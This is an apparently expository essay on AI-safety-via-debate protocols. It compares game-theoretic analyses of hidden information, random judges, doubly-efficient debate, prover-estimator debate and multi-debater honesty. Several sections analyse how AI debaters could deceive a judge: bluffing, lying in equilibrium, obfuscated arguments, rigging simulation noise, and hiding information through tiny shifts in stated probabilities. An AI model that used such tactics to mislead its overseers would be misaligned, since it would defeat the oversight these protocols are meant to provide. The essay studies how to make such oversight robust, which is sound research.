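To deal with hidden thoughts, Irving and colleagues propose making the debaters as alike as possible. Both use the same weights, the numbers a network learns in training, so neither is stronger than the other. Each also receives the activations the other produced at earlier steps. The two debaters then become "one agent competing against itself".

Sharing activations could work well in the bluffing example. If Alice's activations showed that she thought her evidence was bad, Bob could challenge every bluff, and her chance of winning would fall from 0.6125 to 0.55. Irving and colleagues expect that shared activations would make deliberate lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Because the judge doesn't see the activations, Bob would still have to prove that Alice was lying with an argument the judge could follow.

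Whether sharing information helps with a flawed argument depends on who knows where the flaw is. Suppose one of two claims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one, and Bob can read anything Alice knows from her activations.

| Who knows which claim is false | Bob's chance of choosing it from the transcript | Bob's chance with Alice's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither debater | 1/2 | 1/2 |
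| Alice only | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both debaters | 1 | 1 |

Sharing changes only the middle row. The Bernoulli debate belongs in the top row because Barnes played both sides, so each debater knew all of the other's thoughts.

Irving and colleagues propose a safeguard for training: Alice's activations should enter Bob's network as fixed inputs, so that the training algorithm can't adjust them for their effect on his moves. This prevents the algorithm from directly training her activations to mislead Bob, but Alice still wins more often when he misreads them. Rewarding her for winning might therefore favour internal states that are hard to interpret.

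With language models, much of the sharing would be easy. A network's activations depend only on its weights and input, so a copy can reproduce them by reading the same text. Bob would also need Alice's private instructions and any notes she wrote before speaking.

A commenter on the post by Barnes and colleagues objected that copies need not know the same things. If two copies of a person raced to solve different puzzles, each would concentrate on its own and not know what the other had learned, even if both could see both puzzles and follow each other's thoughts. Similarly, two debaters could rationally spend their effort on opposite sides of the question. One of the researchers replied that they had in mind a single model with two outputs, or one output consulted twice. The researcher was unsure of these details, but thought the larger uncertainty was whether anything along these lines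 would work.

Limited computation can lead to hidden information. The debaters start with the same knowledge, but once they have worked on different things, each knows something that the other would have to use computation to learn. Bob can read Alice's activations, but making sense of them uses some of his own limited computation. This would also weaken cross-examination, because Barnes and colleagues' argument about long computations assumes that each debater can predict the other's answers.

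Another disadvantage of using copies is that they share blind spots. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) cites earlier work on how shared errors limit groups of models, and evidence that similar models can converge on a majority view in discussion. When both debaters make the same mistake, neither can see it, however much of their thinking they show each other.

### Experiments with unequal debaters

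Few experiments test what happens when one debater knows something the other does not, and none of the three studies below does. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses "information-asymmetric" in its usual sense, for debates in which both debaters read the source text and the judge does not. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues varied the asymmetry between debaters and judge across several types of tasks, including mathematics, coding and images. Carro and colleagues' 2026 study with human judges used two copies of one model. They suggest that debate may work best when the gap between debaters and judge is neither very small nor very large.

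*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) came closer, because its four models differed in ability and the researchers recorded what each model believed before the debate. The models were more persuasive when defending a side that matched their beliefs, so a belief that a debater never states can still influence the verdict. Better arguments don't seem to explain this, because the models' arguments against their own beliefs scored higher for quality in pairwise comparisons. Since the questions had no correct answers, the study can't show whether the effect leads to better verdicts.

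Studies in which models discuss a question without competing for a reward have tested larger differences in ability. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), pairs of models acted as judges and discussed their verdicts for up to three rounds. When the researchers paired Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, with one of three much stronger models, accuracy rose by 29 to 32 percentage points between the first round and the final decision. Pairs from the same family, and pairs of top models, gained 0.5 to 5 points.

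The study presents these figures as only suggestive. When its software couldn't read a verdict in the first round, it recorded a vote for answer A, and in later rounds it kept the previous verdict. It didn't log how often it did this, so some of the gain may come from the small model stating its verdict more clearly in later rounds. One would also expect this gain if the weak model simply deferred to the strong one. The experiment also gave neither model a reason to bluff.

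A direct test would give each debater a different half of a story and reward only the winner. Researchers could then count how often a debater falsely claims that its half supports its position, and how often its opponent fails to challenge the claim. Based on the bluffing example, false claims should become rarer if each debater can also read the other's half.

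## Does a random judge make the game imperfect?

In the bluffing example, the game had imperfect information because only Alice knew whether her evidence was good. Judges are another source of chance. Two people who read the same transcript may disagree, and one person may decide differently on another day. This randomness alone does not make the information imperfect. If both debaters always know the same things about the judge, however little, backward induction still solves a debate with visible moves, and neither debater needs to randomise.

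### A coin toss after the debate

Suppose the judge reads the finished transcript and then picks a winner at random, with probabilities that depend on the transcript, as in the interview example. Neither debater moves after the random choice, so neither has to act without knowing its result. Backward induction still solves the game once each verdict is replaced with the honest debater's chance of winning, and Kuhn's theorem guarantees that both debaters have optimal pure strategies.

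### A judge drawn before the debate

In a new version of the interview debate, chance picks an engineer or a recruiter as the judge, with equal probability, before the debate begins. Neither debater learns who the judge is. The honest debater speaks first, citing either Eve's projects (A) or her qualifications (B), and the opponent replies by attacking either the résumé (X) or the authorship of the projects (Y).

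| Honest debater's chance of winning | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|
| Argument A, engineer judging | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Argument A, recruiter judging | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Argument A, average | 0.55 | 0.7 |
| Argument B, either judge | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Formally, the hidden draw gives this game imperfect information, since neither debater knows the judge when it moves.

The draw can nevertheless move to the end. Let π(j) be the probability of judge j, and uⱼ(s) the chance that judge j sides with the honest debater after reading transcript s. Let P(s) be the probability that the two debaters' strategies produce s. Neither debater knows the judge, so P(s) is the same for every j. The honest debater's chance of winning is therefore

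Σⱼ π(j) Σₛ P(s) uⱼ(s) = Σₛ P(s) [Σⱼ π(j) uⱼ(s)].

On the left, chance picks the judge before the debaters produce a transcript, and on the right, chance picks the judge afterwards. The two sides are equal for every pair of strategies, so both games have the same value and the same equilibria. The game on the right has perfect information because nobody moves after the draw.

The expression in square brackets is the table's average for argument A. The opponent answers A with X, which leaves the honest debater 0.55. Since B is worth only 0.4, the honest debater opens with A, and the value is 0.55.

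Gezer's debates contain a hidden draw of this kind. A judge with a fixed amount of memory checks a machine that reads its input through several heads at once. One debater reports what every head reads, but the judge can follow only one head, which it picks by private coin tosses. The judge sends the debaters no messages, so the game would be the same if it picked the head after they had finished. If it announced its pick beforehand, the debater could lie about the other heads without being caught. With four heads, the judge catches a false report with probability 1/4. A debater who has to lie in each of 17 runs goes uncaught less than 1% of the time.

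### Random questions that both debaters hear

A judge may also act at random during the debate, for example by tossing a coin to decide which claim to ask about. If both debaters hear the question, the toss is a public chance move, and each later position is alone in its information set. Backward induction averages over the possible questions, and pure strategies remain optimal.

Public randomness can still change the game's value. If the organisers announce the judge at the start, the honest debater argues A before the engineer, the opponent replies with Y, and the honest debater wins with probability 0.6. Before the recruiter, it argues B and wins with probability 0.4. Its average probability of winning is 0.50, compared with 0.55 when nobody knows the judge.

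A visible reaction has a similar effect. Suppose the engineer nods at argument A with probability 0.8 and the recruiter with probability 0.2. After a nod, both debaters assign probability 0.8 to the judge being the engineer, and the opponent's best attack is Y, which leaves the honest debater with 0.64. Without a nod, the opponent chooses X, which leaves the honest debater with 0.34. The average is 0.49, so the reaction helps the opponent, who speaks next.

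*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* uses "trusted randomness" to draw a yes-or-no answer from a stated probability. That draw is a public chance move. The protocol still has imperfect information, because it questions one debater without showing that debater the rest of the debate.

### When only one debater knows the judge

Suppose the honest debater learns who the judge is but the opponent doesn't. The honest debater could argue A before the engineer and B before the recruiter, but the opponent would infer the judge from the argument and answer A with Y, for an average of 0.50. The honest debater could instead ignore what it knows and always argue A, which gives 0.55.

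It can do better by randomising. It always argues A before the engineer and argues A half the time before the recruiter. It then wins with probability (0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4) / 2 = 0.6 against X and (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) / 2 = 0.6 against Y. The opponent can keep this probability from exceeding 0.6 by answering A with X two-thirds of the time and with Y otherwise. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, so the hidden knowledge now matters.

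| Who knows the judge | How the debaters play | Honest debater's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | A, then X | 0.55 |
| Both | A, then Y before the engineer; B before the recruiter | 0.50 |
| Honest debater only | Both randomise | 0.60 |
| Opponent only | A or B; the opponent picks the better attack for the judge | 0.40 |

If only the opponent knows which judge was drawn, neither debater needs to randomise. The honest debater speaks only once, so the draw can move to just after its argument, where the opponent sees it. If the honest debater spoke again after the attack, it would have to guess the judge from the opponent's choice of attack, and the draw could no longer be postponed.

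Questioning the debaters separately also gives them different information. Over many rounds, these private messages let a judge decide problems in EXP, not only those in PSPACE. Two copies of one model start with the same knowledge of the judge, so differences in what they know are more likely to come from private questions or instructions than from training.

### What noise changes

Noise can make the best move harder to find without changing which move is best. Suppose argument A wins with probability 0.55 and argument B with probability 0.4. If the judge reverses its verdict one time in five, a winning probability of p becomes 0.2 + 0.6p, so A's falls to 0.53 and B's rises to 0.44. A is still better, but its lead has shrunk from 15 percentage points to 9. Reversing verdicts with probability e multiplies every gap by 1 − 2e. If two arguments were only one point apart before the noise, training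 would hardly favour the better one, because the number of wins in 100 debates typically varies by about five through luck alone. Noise that affects one kind of argument more than another can also change which argument is best.

Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges as one remedy for judges who cling to their prior beliefs. If one random judge favors an argument with probability p, a majority of three judges drawn independently favors it with probability 3p² − 2p³, so 0.55 becomes about 0.57 and 0.4 becomes about 0.35. The vote widens the gap between the two arguments' chances of winning, but if most of the pool leans toward the wrong answer, it also makes that answer more likely to win. The debaters can still treat the vote as a single weighted coin toss after the debate.

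A debater who expects to lose also has a reason to gamble. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a player who is behind may start a large fight that worsens the expected score but raises the chance of winning. Suppose the judge scores Bob between −1 and 1 and names him the winner if the score is positive. If Bob argues steadily, he will score −0.2 and certainly lose. A bold claim would score 0.5 with probability 0.3 and −0.8 with probability 0.7, so Bob should make it because it gives him a 30% chance of winning.

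If the judge gave Bob the score itself and Alice its negative, the bold claim would be worth −0.41 to Bob on average, and he would do better to argue steadily. Irving and colleagues propose scores of this kind to discourage gambles that worsen the average. They also think gambling can be useful, since a losing debater may search for a subtle argument that turns out to matter, but they worry that debaters may also raise the variance by misleading the judge. Scoring is harder for the judge than choosing a winner, and it doesn't deter a lie that improves the liar's average score.

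### A protocol for human answers that vary

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives a protocol for questions whose answers depend on many uncertain human judgements. One of its examples is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The researcher plans to search the literature, drop studies with clear methodological flaws and combine the rest. People may disagree about whether a particular study has a clear flaw.

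The paper models such a plan as a procedure of T steps that asks a human a question at some of them. Each answer is an independent random yes or no, with a fixed probability of yes for each question. The correct overall answer is yes if the procedure ends in yes more than two-thirds of the time, and no if it does so less than one-third of the time. The theorem does not cover cases in between.

Alice claims that the answer is yes, and Bob disputes it.

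1. At each step, Alice states the probability that the outcome is yes, given the outcomes so far.
2. The debaters jointly produce a random number between 0 and 1. The outcome is yes if the number is at most Alice's probability.
3. Bob may stop the debate and challenge the probability that Alice has just stated.
4. If he does, the judge samples many human answers to that one question. Bob wins if the share of yes answers is too far from Alice's figure, and otherwise Alice wins.
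5. If Bob never stops the debate, the outcome of the last step decides the winner.

Suppose Alice says that a human would find a clear flaw in a certain study with probability 3/4, and Bob challenges her. If about three-quarters of the raters find a flaw, Alice wins the whole debate, and the judge never has to check the other steps.

How accurate Alice's figures must be depends on how quickly errors add up. Suppose a procedure ends in yes only if a thousand human answers are all yes. If each answer is yes with probability 0.9995, the procedure ends in yes about 61% of the time, but if each is yes with probability 0.9985, it does so only about 22% of the time. In the theorem, a number K measures this sensitivity. If the probabilities of the human answers shift by at most δ, the probability that the procedure ends in yes must shift by less than Kδ. K is at least 380 in this example, but about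 1 for a procedure that picks one of the thousand questions at random and returns the answer.

For a procedure with sensitivity K, the theorem guarantees that the debater with the right answer can win with probability at least 3/5, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Up to constant factors, the honest debater takes K²T log T steps and the judge needs K² human answers, so the number of human answers doesn't grow with T if K stays fixed. But K can be as large as T, and the protocol saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

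The proof allows for three sources of error. Honest Alice estimates each probability by sampling, and small errors in her estimates change the final outcome by at most 1/150. There is also a small chance that one of her estimates is badly wrong, and a small chance that the judge's sample is badly wrong. Together, these errors lower her chance of winning from two-thirds to about 0.63. A similar argument for an honest Bob limits a dishonest Alice's chance of winning to 2/5.

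### Conditions and costs

A constant number of human answers can still be very large. With K = 1, the constants in the proof require about 20 million answers to settle one challenge. Some of that number comes from loose bounds, and the computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. But Alice's figure must be accurate to within 1/600, and on an evenly split question the judge would need 360,000 answers just to reduce the standard error to half that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure of 43 look-ups for a trillion-gate circuit assumes a judge without noise.

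The human answers must also vary independently around the right probability. Drawing a new rater for each one makes the answers independent, by the same averaging as with the engineer and the recruiter, but doesn't correct mistakes that most raters share. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* leaves open how to handle questions that human judges systematically get wrong. The debaters must also predict human answers very accurately. Humans must be able to judge every step, which rules out the compressed reasoning that leads to obfuscated arguments.

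Li and colleagues need a similar kind of stability, although they treat each human judgement as a fixed yes or no. In one example, a claim is true if most published papers support it. Suppose Alice says two-thirds do, but the claim is false. Then she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support, so Bob can pick one of her supporting papers at random and catch a lie with probability at least 1/4. If she says 50 out of 99 do, a single false paper would overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the paper's rules, Alice loses if she relies on such a narrow majority. The randomness in this example comes from Bob's choice of paper, not from the judge.

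The tolerance also lets Alice vary her probabilities slightly with almost no effect on her chance of winning. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show how she could use this freedom to pass on information unrelated to the question being debated. In a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe, for instance, she could shift each probability slightly up or down depending on whether neglected maintenance caused the damage. If the shift is less than 1/(2400K), her chance of winning stays within about 1.5 percentage points of the procedure's own chance of ending in yes. The information she reveals grows with the square of the shift times the number of steps. With K = 1, revealing much would take around six million steps, up to a constant that their result leaves open.

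Their remedy lets Bob challenge the average error over a run of recent steps. A run of 256 steps is enough to expose a constant shift of 1/(2400K), and Alice then wins at most one debate in 150. However, the judge has to sample human answers for the whole run.

### Whether the protocol needs hidden copies

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* states its theorem for debates with cross-examination, but in its protocol copies of the debaters are questioned only to produce the random number at each step. A copy of Alice gives one number and a copy of Bob gives another, and neither copy has seen the other's number. The debaters add the two and keep only the fractional part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If either number is uniformly random, the result is too, so neither debater can rig it alone. If they announced their numbers in turn, whoever went second could choose the result.

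As written, the game therefore has a simultaneous move at every step, and honest play in those moves is a mixed strategy. But the copies only stand in for a coin that both sides can trust. The computer-checked version uses an outside source of randomness, so it needs no copies for this step. Alice's statement is then a visible move, the random number is a public chance move, and the judge samples after the debate has stopped. If Alice states her probabilities to a fixed number of decimal places, the game is finite and has perfect information, so both debaters have optimal pure strategies. The honest debaters in the proof still estimate probabilities by random sampling, but they do this to save computation, not to make their moves unpredictable.

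### Debating a random simulation

A dishonest Alice can defeat the halving protocol by choosing the noise in a random simulation. If the simulation includes 100 coin tosses, she can report heads every time.

Irving and colleagues considered two replies for Bob. He could point to a quantity that develops implausibly, such as the number of heads, but they doubted that one always exists. He could also present a second plausible run that leads to a different answer, which would suggest that single runs can't settle the question. But a dishonest Bob could do the same to discredit a fair run. They left finding a natural protocol as an open problem.

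The 2023 protocol solves part of this problem by keeping Alice from choosing the noise. She has to state a probability of 1/2 for each toss, and a number she cannot control then determines the outcome. If she states 0.9, Bob can challenge her and the judge can check. Honest debaters therefore produce a run whose probabilities are close to those of the real simulation.

The protocol lacks the main advantage of halving, which is that a debate of n rounds can check a simulation of 2^n steps. Alice can't name the halfway state before the debaters have drawn all the random outcomes that lead to it, so they have to go through every step. The paper raises the question of whether debate can handle computations too long to write out in a transcript that humans could check, while giving the honest debater an efficient strategy.

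Chaotic simulations are also difficult, but the theorem may still be useful for some questions about them. It depends on how much the probability of the final yes or no changes, not on how far individual runs diverge. In a weather simulation, a tiny change may alter whether it rains on a given day next year but hardly affect the average rainfall over a decade. A question about the average could therefore have a small K even if no debater can predict a single run.

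## Does honesty need a pure equilibrium?

Debaters who see every move and have no private knowledge always have optimal pure strategies. But debaters can lie in a pure equilibrium, and an honest debater can win by choosing some of its moves at random, so designers can't judge whether a protocol makes debaters honest by whether its equilibrium is pure.

### A false answer that is always best

Kovařík and Carey analyse a simple game they call feature debate. The world is a list of facts, or features, and the question asks for a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Both debaters know every feature. Each gives a number as its answer, and they then take turns revealing features. The model doesn't include lies about features, because the judge could check a claim and punish the liar. The judge updates correctly on each revealed feature but ignores that the debaters chose which ones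 to reveal. A debater's score is the distance between its opponent's answer and the judge's final belief, minus the distance between its own answer and that belief.

Suppose the question is whether a boiler passed all ten of its safety tests, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. The boiler did pass them all, so the true answer is 1. As far as the judge knows, it had an even chance of passing each test, independently of the others. Each debater can reveal three of the test results.

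The judge starts with a belief of 1/1,024 that the boiler passed every test. A debater arguing for a high number reveals three passes, which raises this to 1/128. The other debater reveals three irrelevant facts, such as the boiler's colour, which don't change the belief. The final belief is therefore 1/128 whoever speaks first, and each debater does best to answer 1/128, whatever the other debater says. Telling the truth against an opponent who answers 1/128 would score −127/128, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the only equilibrium, both debaters say that the boiler almost certainly failed a test, although they know it is safe.

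If each debater could reveal ten features, either could show all ten passes, and the truth would win. Kovařík and Carey prove this for any question that depends on no more features than one debater can reveal. Even with nine features each, the judge's belief would reach only 1/2.

The judge's mistake is to ignore the opponent's choice of evidence. A single failed test would have won the opponent the debate, so a judge who wondered why it was talking about colour would conclude, by the same unravelling argument as before, that it had no failed test to show.

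Kovařík and Carey suggest that if a debate's result changes when the debaters swap speaking order, the debate may not track the truth. In their model, the largest error among the optimal answers is at least half the difference between the final beliefs under the two orders. But a debate can also fail without this warning sign. In the boiler debate, swapping the order changes nothing, yet the answer is almost as wrong as possible.

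### Why three debaters may lie when two would not

In Sornwanee's model, whether the debaters are honest depends on how many there are. The question has two possible answers, and all the debaters know which is correct. They commit to answers one at a time, and each sees the earlier answers. If they all agree, the judge must accept their answer. Otherwise, each debater presents a piece of evidence for its answer in every round, and the judge then accepts the answer that seems more likely. One debater, picked at random from those who gave the accepted answer, receives a reward of 1. Debaters also slightly prefer to mislead the judge, so each receives a small penalty when the judge accepts the correct answer.

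Evidence for the true answer is slightly more convincing than evidence for the false one. With enough rounds, the judge's initial belief no longer affects the outcome. The answer with more supporters wins, and the true answer wins a tie.

This game has perfect information, and backward induction finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each debater makes the best choice at every position, including positions that never arise. With two debaters and a penalty of 0.2, the second debater's average payoffs are as follows.

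| First debater's answer | Second tells the truth | Second lies |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 |
| Lie | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.5 |

The second debater tells the truth in either case. The first debater therefore gets 0.3 for telling the truth and −0.2 for lying, so both tell the truth.

With three debaters there are no ties. Let the penalty be 0.1, and start with the third debater.

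- If the first two agree, the third joins them, because a lone dissenter gets no reward. If they disagree, the third decides the outcome. The truth gives it 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and a lie gives it 0.5, so it lies.
- If the first debater told the truth, the second gets about 0.23 by agreeing. By lying, it creates a split that the third will settle in its favour, which gives it 0.5. If the first debater lied, the second gets 1/3 by joining in and nothing by telling the truth. It lies in both cases.
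- The first debater gets nothing from the truth, because the other two will lie. It gets 1/3 from a lie, so all three lie.

In Sornwanee's theorem, everyone tells the truth if the number of debaters n is even, and everyone lies if it is odd. The proof for even n works backwards. Once more than n/2 debaters have lied, the lie is certain to win and the rest join it. Until then, each debater tells the truth. A debater whose lie doesn't create a majority earns nothing, because everyone afterwards will tell the truth. A debater whose lie creates a majority earns at most 1/(n/2 + 1), but would earn 1/(n/2) minus the penalty by telling the truth. Lying therefore earns less as long as the penalty is below 4/(n(n + 2)), and Sornwanee assumes a penalty below 1/n². Sornwanee's proof makes this comparison only for the last debater, but it holds for earlier ones too.

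The argument also works for odd n, though Sornwanee only sketches it. Each debater lies unless a majority has already told the truth. The debater who could complete that majority earns 2/(n + 1) by lying and at most that amount minus the penalty by telling the truth, so lying is better by at least the penalty.

The result therefore depends on two small quantities. When n is even, the debaters give whichever answer is easier to support, and when n is odd, they give whichever answer they slightly prefer the judge to accept. Sornwanee also proves the converse theorem. If the truth is harder to support and the debaters prefer to inform the judge, they are honest when n is odd and lie when n is even. By the same reasoning, any number of debaters would be honest if the truth were easier to support and they preferred to inform the judge.

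The theorem assumes that there are only two answers, that winners share the reward, that the judge ignores how debaters select evidence, and that each debater can predict exactly how all the later ones will reason. Two-debater games like Irving and colleagues' are the favourable case if the truth is easier to support. Unlike the usual debate, the theorem's game is also not zero-sum, because all the debaters gain a little when the judge is wrong.

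If the debaters instead commit to their answers simultaneously, then with two debaters, telling the truth is still better whatever the other one says, as both rows of the table show. With three, universal honesty becomes an equilibrium, because a lone liar gets no reward and is still penalized. But universal lying is also an equilibrium, because a lone truth-teller gets nothing, so hiding the answers does not guarantee honesty.

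### When hiding or showing moves cannot hurt

A good protocol should not make the honest debater rely on what others will do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* requires each side to have a fixed honest strategy that wins with a stated probability above one half whenever that side is right. The honest debater has limited running time, but its opponent may have unlimited time. Because the guarantee holds against every opponent, some changes to what the debaters can see do not affect honesty.

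**The honest debater is no worse off when its opponent cannot see some of its moves.** Suppose the honest strategy h wins with probability at least c against every opponent when all moves are visible. If some of h's moves are then hidden, any strategy s the opponent can use is also available in the open game, because the opponent can ignore the extra moves it sees there. Playing s produces the same debates with the same probabilities in both games, so h still wins against s with probability at least c.

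This proof requires that the honest debater still sees everything it uses and that the judge's rule stays the same. Simultaneous statements can break the first condition because they hide each debater's move from the other. In the prime-counting debate, hiding Alice's split from Bob does harm when Bob is the honest debater, but not when Alice is. Since a designer doesn't know which debater is honest, the rules can safely hide a move only if neither debater's honest strategy uses it.

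**If the honest strategy h is also deterministic, showing the opponent its workings, such as activations, private notes or planned replies, cannot hurt it.** Suppose h uses only the transcript t. Its workings are then a fixed function w(t), so the move of an opponent that reads them still depends only on t. That opponent is playing one of the strategies that h already beats. Reading the workings may save the opponent a lot of computation, so the original guarantee has to cover opponents with enough computing power to work out w(t) themselves.

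Both arguments apply to a simple protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* for questions on which human judgements are fixed. Alice writes out a whole computation, Bob names a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Whoever is right wins with certainty, using a deterministic strategy. The honest debater could therefore share its activations, as Irving and colleagues propose, without reducing its chance of winning.

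Showing the workings can hurt the honest debater if it plays randomly. In the interview debate with simultaneous statements, the honest debater argues from Eve's projects 40% of the time and from her qualifications 60% of the time, and wins with probability 0.6 against any opponent. An opponent that could see which argument was coming would always choose the better attack, reducing that probability to 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.36. This is less than the 0.4 the honest debater could get by always arguing from qualifications. The protocol for varying human answers has the same weakness when copies of the debaters supply the random numbers.

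The argument also fails if the honest debater's workings reveal the judge's hidden coin tosses. When the judge might be an engineer or a recruiter, the honest debater wins with probability 0.55 by arguing from projects, provided the opponent doesn't know which judge it is facing. If the honest debater knew the judge and the opponent could read this from its activations, arguing from projects would win with probability only 0.40. A guarantee that averages over the judge's coin tosses therefore covers only opponents who can't see them, whereas a strategy that wins for every outcome of the tosses also covers opponents who can.

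### Prover-estimator debate

No honest strategy can beat every opponent in an ordinary recursive debate if debaters can make obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither side can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* changes the debaters' roles so that the one checking an argument doesn't have to find its flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks claims into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true.

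1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small starting reward if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's probability.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into a few sub-claims. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to them.
3. The rules compare Bob's earlier probability for the claim with the one that his new estimates imply. Alice gains the difference if she named the right direction and loses it if she named the wrong one.
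4. Alice chooses a sub-claim, which becomes the claim for the next round.
5. After the last split, a human judges the remaining claim, and the rules compare Bob's probability with that verdict. Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten sub-claims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be it, so he gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true and the whole claim a 0% chance. Alice picks a sub-claim, says that 90% is too low and sends it to the human. She gains 0.1 with probability 0.9 and loses 0.9 with probability 0.1, so her expected gain is zero. In an ordinary debate, Bob would lose nine times in ten.

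Bob could give the same estimates if all ten sub-claims were true. Alice would know that his verdict on the whole claim was completely wrong, but she could gain only 0.1 from any one sub-claim. The protocol deals with this by raising the stakes by a factor ρ in each round, so that a small gain later outweighs whatever she lost earlier. It also requires Alice's argument to be stable, meaning that if each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the overall conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. Ten sub-claims that must all be true need ρ = 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

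The original version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, which give the chance that one sub-claim is true given the answers to others. The July 2026 revision corrected the theorem by using each sub-claim's overall probability instead.

The theorem gives the two debaters different guarantees. An honest Alice who can solve every sub-claim in a stable argument gets an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against every Bob, however powerful, where d is the number of splits. With ρ = 4 and five splits, this bound is 1/4,096. Bob's guarantee is only that for every Alice there is some Bob who keeps her average reward to at most the share of questions she answers correctly, divided by ρ^(d+1), plus an error that shrinks as he does more computation.

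The proof builds this Bob for one particular Alice. He starts by assigning equal probability to every combination of answers. If a test that uses Alice's abilities can tell his estimates from the truth, averaged over the questions, the proof adjusts the estimates to pass that test, and repeats this until no such test remains. This takes only a limited number of adjustments, so Bob does not need much more computation than Alice. But nobody could carry out the construction, because each adjustment requires the correct answers, so training has to find such a Bob some other way. The computation he needs also grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each split, and for ten sub-claims this factor alone is about a billion.

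The corresponding equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other chooses its best reply. If Alice leads, and stable and solvable arguments exist for nearly all questions, she answers nearly all questions correctly in every such equilibrium. *Avoiding Obfuscation* therefore recommends several training updates to Bob for each update to Alice, so that he has time to adapt to her latest strategy. The guarantee is an average over questions, so Alice may still profit from a false answer to a particular one. The theorem also doesn't give Bob one strategy that works against every Alice, so the argument that an honest debater can't be hurt by having its moves hidden doesn't apply to him.

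### A guarantee for every question

For the same class of stable arguments, Li and colleagues give a protocol in which Bob has a single strategy that works against every Alice on every question.

1. Alice answers the question, splits the claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Her answers must support the main claim under a rule agreed in advance, such as a majority vote.
2. Bob checks how easily errors in those answers could overturn the conclusion. If the sensitivity is above a set limit ρ, Alice loses.
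3. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that he calculates from the rule and Alice's answers. Alice then splits that sub-claim, and so on.
4. After d splits, a human judges the one claim that is left. Alice wins if her answer to it matches the human's.

In the published-papers example, where Alice says that two-thirds of the papers support a claim, the sensitivity is 4, the reciprocal of Bob's 1/4 chance of catching a lie. If she relies on 50 papers out of 99, the sensitivity is 50, and she loses at the second step for any limit below 50.

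Bob sometimes checks some sub-claims with higher probability than others. Suppose that Eve deserves an interview if her key qualification is genuine and at least two of her three projects are her own work. Alice says that all four sub-claims are true. If Eve doesn't deserve an interview, either the qualification is fake or at least two of the projects are not hers. Bob gives the qualification a weight of 1 and each project a weight of 1/2, for a total of 2.5, so he checks the qualification with probability 0.4 and each project with probability 0.2. In either case, he picks a false sub-claim with probability at least 0.4.

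The general proof uses weights in the same way. Bob gives the sub-claims the smallest total weight for which every set of errors that would change the conclusion still has a weight of at least 1. This total is the argument's fractional block sensitivity, and Bob can calculate it by linear programming. If the main claim is false, Alice's false answers must form such a set, because correcting them all would change the conclusion. Bob then picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice now has to defend it, and the same reasoning applies to the next split. After d splits, Bob wins with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

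With ρ = 4, Bob therefore catches a false answer in at least one debate out of 4^d. At a depth of five, this is one in 1,024, and Bob would catch Alice with 95% probability over about 3,070 debates. If each split has 96 sub-claims, the full tree has about 8.2 billion bottom-level claims. An honest Alice with a stable argument that she can solve never loses, so a single loss justifies rejecting her answer.

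### Random choices in an open debate

Bob has to randomise in this protocol even though both debaters see every move. Backward induction guarantees that he also has an optimal pure strategy, which is to pick a false sub-claim, but he may not be able to compute which ones are false. To randomise, he only needs to know how the conclusion depends on Alice's answers, not whether any of them are correct, as Li and colleagues point out. In a debate with simultaneous statements, by contrast, a debater randomises to keep its opponent from predicting its argument, and more computing power would not remove the need to randomise.

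Alice still must not be able to predict Bob's choices. If she knew which paper he would pick, she could answer truthfully about that one and lie about enough of the others to support a false conclusion. Bob can prevent this by making each random choice only after Alice has answered. His activations from earlier steps then contain nothing about the choice, so sharing them does not reveal it.

Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters. This is not quite true for Bob in a single debate, because if he knew where the lies were he could win every time instead of once in 1,024. It is nearly true when the organisers repeat the debate often enough and reject Alice's answer if she loses even once. An honest Bob then almost always wins when Alice's answer is false, so no other strategy could do much better.

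| | Prover-estimator debate | Protocol of Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Honest Alice | Positive average reward against every Bob | Certain win against every Bob |
| Honest Bob | For each Alice, some Bob limits her reward | One strategy works against every Alice |
| Scope | Average over questions | Every question |
| Bob's task | Estimate probabilities that Alice can't improve on | Measure sensitivity and sample sub-claims |
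| Equilibrium | Stackelberg, with Alice leading | Dominant strategies, given enough repetitions |

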